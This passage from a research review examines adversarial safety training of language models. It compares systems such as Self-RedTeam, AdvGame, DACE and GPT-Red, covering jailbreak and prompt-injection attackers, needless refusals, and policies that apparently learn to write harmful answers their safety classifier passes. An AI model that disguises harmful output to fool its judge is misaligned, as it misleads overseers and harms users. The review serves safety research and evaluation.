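In practice, developers usually stop when their attacker no longer finds a successful attack. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that this attacker's true success rate is below about 0.3%. An attacker with the same methods and a million attempts could still succeed almost 3,000 times. The test also doesn't measure how well other methods would work. In Tamber and colleagues' work, training against one attack barely reduced the success of another.

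A plateau like the one in Wolf and colleagues' experiment is even weaker evidence, because progress can slow well before the process reaches a stable point.

### Converging to the labelers' mistakes

Every guarantee above depends on treating some judge's verdicts as correct. The judge is the source of the labels in performative prediction and DAgger, the reward model in Liu and colleagues' game, and, for an attacker, whoever decides that an attempt has failed.

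Suppose the annotators make the same mistake as the cost model and label the disguised harmful answer safe. The new labels agree with the old scores, so retraining changes nothing and the process is at a stable point. At β = 0.1, 99.7% of the policy's responses are harmful. If a reward model learned from the same annotators, the policy could also be at an equilibrium in the attacker's game. A red-teamer who relied on these annotators would report no successful attacks of this kind.

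Mistakes don't have to be unanimous to have this effect. Suppose a fraction q of annotators label the disguised answer harmful. If we ignore the pairwise term in the Safe RLHF loss, the remaining label terms are lowest on average when

C = ln(q/(1 − q))

This score is above zero only if more than half of the annotators catch the harm. The table shows what happens in the three-response example at β = 0.1 if the cost model learns that score exactly.

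| Annotators who catch the harm | Cost model's score | Disguised answer's share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | Less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 49% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 98.8% |

If 70% of annotators catch the harm, the other 30% do little damage, because with more labels the correct majority becomes clear. If only 40% catch it, more labels from the same annotators bring the score closer to −0.41, and the policy keeps giving the disguised answer about half the time. To change this, the developer needs annotators who are better at recognizing the harm, such as subject specialists.

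## Experiments that train attacker, policy and judge together

Most of the repairs described so far stopped after one or two rounds. ARES attacked its repaired system only once more, and Adv-RM ran two rounds. Six other systems train an attacker and a policy against each other for much longer, often hundreds or thousands of steps. By the end, the attack success rate has usually fallen to a few percent, but not to zero. Tests with other attackers and other judges find much more remaining harm than those low rates suggest.

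### Which parts each system updates

Liu and colleagues, whose equilibrium theorem assumes a fixed scorer, train a single model as both attacker and policy in Self-RedTeam. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, which trains separate models at the same time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also use separate models, but freeze one while updating the other. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also retrains the judge. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trains one attacker against many policies.

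| System | Attacker | Policy | Judge | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Updated; same model as the policy | Updated; Qwen2.5 (3B to 14B) or Llama 3.1 (8B) | Fixed; WildGuard | 26,000 seed prompts |
| AdvGame | Updated; separate model | Updated; Qwen2.5 (7B) or Llama 3.1 (8B) | Fixed; a general model of 32B or 70B | Up to 1,000 steps |
| MAGIC | Updated in turn | Updated in turn; Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B) or Llama 3.1 (8B) | Fixed; Qwen3Guard | At least 300 steps |
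| DACE | Updated in turn, with a reward for variety | Updated in turn, with old attacks replayed; same models as MAGIC | Fixed; Qwen3Guard | At least 300 steps |
| TriPlay-RL | Updated in turn | Updated in turn; Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B) | Updated on other models' votes | Up to 16 iterations of 200 steps |
| GPT-Red | Updated; starts from GPT-5.5 | Several at once; GPT-5-series models | Fixed checks and graders | About as much computation as a recent GPT-5-series post-training run |

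In most of these systems, the attacker receives a plain request, called a seed prompt, and rewrites it to mislead the policy. Seeds can be harmful or harmless, and the harmless ones are meant to discourage the policy from refusing everything.

The policy benefits from the judge's false negatives, while the attacker benefits from its false positives, which count as successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited false positives. In one case, the policy was instructed never to output Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Joint training can therefore reveal false positives that training the policy alone would miss, but it doesn't correct them if the judge is fixed.

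### Training against a fixed judge

In Self-RedTeam, WildGuard labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The policy earns reward for safe responses, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of that reward, plus a separate reward for keeping the intent of the seed prompt.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed policy. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than this attacker's, by a measure of similarity in meaning. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks by tactic, 86.3% of the fixed-policy attacker's prompts fell under a single tactic, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's.

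In the reverse test, a policy was trained against attacks that never changed. It became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks, sooner than Self-RedTeam's policy did, and its training curve flattened because it faced no new ones. But on the attack prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, the 14-billion-parameter version still gave harmful responses 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam and 74.2% before training.

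To check whether their policies exploited WildGuard, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3Guard as the judge and kept the same tests, some of which WildGuard scores. The new policy did better than the one trained on WildGuard on 8 of 11 metrics, by 4.0% on average. It did worse on two, both of which measure willingness to answer harmless prompts. If the original gains had come mainly from quirks of WildGuard, changing the training judge should have made the WildGuard scores worse. The result is good evidence that they didn't, but it can't rule out gains from errors that both classifiers make.

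Other groups' tests of the released 7-billion-parameter model support most of the gains. With GPT-4o as the judge, Paulus and colleagues found that harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. On DAN, a collection of attack prompts shared online, they found no improvement, and Wen and colleagues found almost none. Liu and colleagues had reported a drop on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, averaged over three training runs, so the released model may not match that average.

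AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, changes the attacker's reward so that the attacker gains when the policy complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. If the attacker gained whenever the policy lost, it could succeed by making the policy write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame also changes the judge's task to picking the better of two responses, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing responses than at scoring them one at a time.

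They removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how often the Qwen policy gave harmful responses to three sets of attack prompts, according to GPT-4o.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
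| Current models write the training samples | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Freezing the attacker nearly doubled the failures on WildJailbreak, but the policy still got about 87% of the full method's improvement there. The form of the judgment and the source of the training samples both mattered more than whether the attacker was trained. The full method takes its samples from a running average of recent models to keep training stable.

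With the single-response judge, the reward curves looked better for both attacker and policy, even though the benchmark results were worse. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that single scores are easier to exploit. That is plausible, but the curves aren't comparable because they come from different judges. A judge that scores inconsistently would also give the policy worse training data, even if neither the attacker nor the policy exploited it. Scoring samples from both runs with one independent judge throughout training would show whether either run was overoptimizing.

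In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues first teach the attacker 20 styles of rewriting, because an ordinary safety-trained model refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Freezing the attacker had a different effect than it did in AdvGame. With a frozen attacker, the policy gave harmful responses to 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% under the full method, but it answered only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 94.5%. The adapting attacker therefore seems to have helped mainly by limiting needless refusals. When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on plain prompts without any attacker, it answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

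### Unseen attacks and needless refusals

All four fixed-judge systems for harmful requests take their seed prompts from WildJailbreak, so it is not a fully independent test of them. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising a request based on the replies, is a better test. The table shows, before and after training, PAIR's success rate on HarmBench requests and the share of harmless, attack-like prompts that each policy answered.

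| System | PAIR success (Qwen 7B) | Harmless prompts answered (Qwen 7B) | Harmless prompts answered (Llama 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 44% → 32% | 99% → 98% | 98% → 94% |
| MAGIC | 44% → 25% | 99% → 97% | 99% → 97% |
| DACE | 44% → 18% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 96% |
| AdvGame | 45% → 7% | 100% → 94% | 99% → 70% |

AdvGame's figures come from a different test setup, so its lead over the others is only approximate. It also protects against some kinds of attack better than others. Attacks that optimize strings of characters still succeeded 25.3% of the time on its Qwen policy, about the same as the 23.4% that Paulus and colleagues measured for Self-RedTeam. They had trained AdvGame only against readable attacks.

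The Llama version of AdvGame refused or failed to answer 30% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, yet its score on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. XSTest, whose prompts don't imitate attacks, did not detect this problem. Paulus and colleagues also retrained Self-RedTeam on Llama with the published code and found that the share of attack-like harmless prompts it answered fell to 72.8%, far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues reported. How often this model answers such prompts seems to depend heavily on the details of training. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, a Llama policy that didn't reason privately before answering responded to only 52.8% of them.

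### Updating the judge too

In TriPlay-RL, the attacker, policy and judge all start from the same Qwen3 model. The judge classifies each response as harmful, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the policy receives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 respectively.

The labels for retraining the judge come from other models. Several safety models vote on whether a response is safe, and other models assess whether it is helpful. This resembles relabeling, because the responses come from the current policy and other models under attack, but no person labels them. The judge therefore learns any mistakes that most of the voting models share, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop can amplify such errors.

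They tested the judge on 3,000 responses that an ordinary Qwen3 model had given to public safety benchmarks:

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% |

This check was only partly independent. Tan and colleagues built the test set themselves and kept a response only if two automatic labeling methods agreed on its class, which tends to remove the hardest cases. Experts then verified the set. The responses came from a model that had never trained against this judge, so the test can't measure how often the judge misses harm that the policy has learned to disguise.

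After ten iterations, the 14-billion-parameter policy's rate of harmful responses fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. The smaller policies also improved, with some fluctuation, although their judges misclassified more than a third of the test responses. None of the ablations froze the judge while the attacker and policy kept training, so the experiment doesn't show whether updating the judge helped. Tan and colleagues found little change in reasoning, coding or instruction-following, but these tests don't measure needless refusals.

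### One attacker against many policies

GPT-Red mainly learns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the policy reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it disobey its user or developer. Many of these attacks have outcomes that a program can check, such as whether the policy revealed a secret number. The judge is therefore more reliable than most judges of harm, despite cases like the request for Chinese. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red to elicit harmful content, but less extensively.

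In a smaller controlled run, the attack success rate went up and down, falling when the policy learned to resist a strategy and rising when the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the policy's resistance to held-out attacks rose almost steadily, so the two models were not just cycling through the same few strategies, which is what happened in the earlier example of story and code attacks. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the policy, which would be unlikely if the attacker kept forgetting old strategies.

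Wallace and colleagues compared an adapting attacker with two frozen ones, one of which could test its attacks on the policy before submitting them. Policies trained against the adapting attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

When an attacker faced only one policy, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many policies with different weaknesses reduced this problem. In one run with nine frozen policies, attacks that worked on one policy often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each policy.

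OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In tests on held-out attacks, held-out datasets and a held-out domain (agentic coding), GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89% on the best test. Some errors in the tests' labels and rewards kept scores below 100%. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 repeatedly but succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the human-written attacks from a 2025 competition worked. One was graded as a success, but a person found that the grade was wrong. Wallace and colleagues say they measure needless refusals but give no figure.

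### Keeping attacks varied

The narrowing that Wallace and colleagues saw can make an attacker look stronger than it is. Tan and colleagues trained one attacker against fixed models without penalizing repetition. It succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weak model but less than 3% of the time against a stronger one. The full TriPlay-RL attacker succeeded 85.4% of the time against the weak model and 6.6% of the time against the stronger one.

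Yu and colleagues designed DACE to prevent this. They divide attacks into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 harm categories and 10 styles, and measure how evenly past successful attacks fill the grid by their entropy, H. For a new attack x, the attacker earns an extra reward of

max(0, increase in H from adding x / largest increase possible from any cell)

An attack in the least-used cell gets a reward of 1, and one in an overused cell gets 0. Dividing by the largest possible increase keeps the reward from shrinking as the collection grows. Failed attacks get half as much, so the attacker still gets some reward for exploring.

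DACE also replays old attacks so that the policy stays resistant to them. If a stored attack has s successes and f failures, its estimated chance of success is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). One success in one attempt gives 67%, and eight in ten give 75%. Before each round, both counts shrink by a fixed factor (10% by default), because the policy has changed and old results are less informative. DACE chooses attacks by drawing randomly from the range of plausible success rates, so it sometimes retests attacks with little data.

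The variety reward and replay solve different problems. Attacks covered only 34.7% of the grid without the variety reward. When replay was removed instead, they covered 99.1%, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as under the full system. The policy had forgotten them, much as the cost model in the earlier example forgot old exploits.

Late in training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the grid and MAGIC's 46%. The entropies were much closer, at 3.46 and 3.38. These correspond to spreading attacks evenly over about 32 and 29 cells, so most of the extra cells DACE reached held very few attacks. DACE's attacker also named its own strategies, while MAGIC's attacks had to be sorted afterward, which may have affected the comparison.

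### What a low attack success rate can mean

GPT-Red's success rate oscillated. In DACE, each round's attacker succeeded against that round's policy between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time, with no trend toward zero. Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as gradually stabilizing at an equilibrium. AdvGame's final attacker still broke the policy trained with it on 11.3% of HarmBench requests when given ten attempts at each.

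The attack success rate can level off because the policy has become robust, because the attacker has become weaker, or because the judge has started to miss successful attacks. We can check whether the attacker has become weaker by testing it on models it never trained against. Yu and colleagues did this with 600 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the results.

| Attacker | Average on four unfamiliar models | MAGIC's policy | DACE's policy |
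|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

Between steps 150 and 300, the success rate of MAGIC's attacker against the policy it trained with halved. Its success rate against unfamiliar models fell by two thirds, to well below that of an untrained attacker. The attacker's decline could therefore account for the whole drop against its own policy. The attacker may have declined because once almost every attempt fails, all attempts earn similar rewards, and it has little left to learn from.

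DACE's attacker kept improving on unfamiliar models, so general weakness doesn't explain its low success rate against its own policy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy learned a stronger defense. But the untrained attacker succeeded against that policy about twice as often as DACE's attacker did, and it had almost the same success rate against MAGIC's policy as against DACE's. DACE's policy seems to have become especially good at resisting the kinds of rewriting that trained attackers use.

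DACE's policy was much more vulnerable to other kinds of attack than to those used during training, which succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time. In a test with conversations of several turns, a single attack strategy succeeded 37.5% of the time, and at least one of ten strategies worked on 79.1% of requests. On the ten-strategy measure, DACE still did better than MAGIC (85.4%) and the original model (94.9%).

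MAGIC and DACE use Qwen3Guard both for training and for their main safety tests, which makes a fooled judge harder to detect. Both papers also include tests judged by GPT-4o. The next table compares the two judges' results for policies based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on HarmBench requests that no attacker had rewritten.

| Policy | Harmful according to Qwen3Guard | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
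|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| DACE | 0.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard measured similar amounts of harm in the original model's responses. In the responses after training, GPT-4o measured about 7 times as much harm as Qwen3Guard for MAGIC and about 13 times as much for DACE. MAGIC reduced harm by 92% according to Qwen3Guard but by 48% according to GPT-4o.

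We would expect this if the policies had learned to write harmful responses that Qwen3Guard passes, but it isn't proof. Self-RedTeam's policy shows a fourfold gap even though it trained against WildGuard, so some of the difference may come from errors that safety classifiers share, or from GPT-4o applying a stricter standard. The close agreement before training may also be partly luck, since the judges differed widely on the original Llama model (9.4% and 26.7%). The two tests may have differed in more than the judge. Yu and colleagues report that DACE still beats MAGIC under two other judges, which supports the ranking but not the near-zero rates. To find out how much harm remains, people would need to read the responses on which Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o disagree.

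GPT-Red provides the best evidence that a low success rate reflects a robust policy. Its attacker kept getting stronger against other models, programs could check many of the outcomes, and attacks that people had written independently also failed. But GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, not against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Some of the drop in success rate to below 4% may therefore reflect an attacker that had not yet adapted to its new target.
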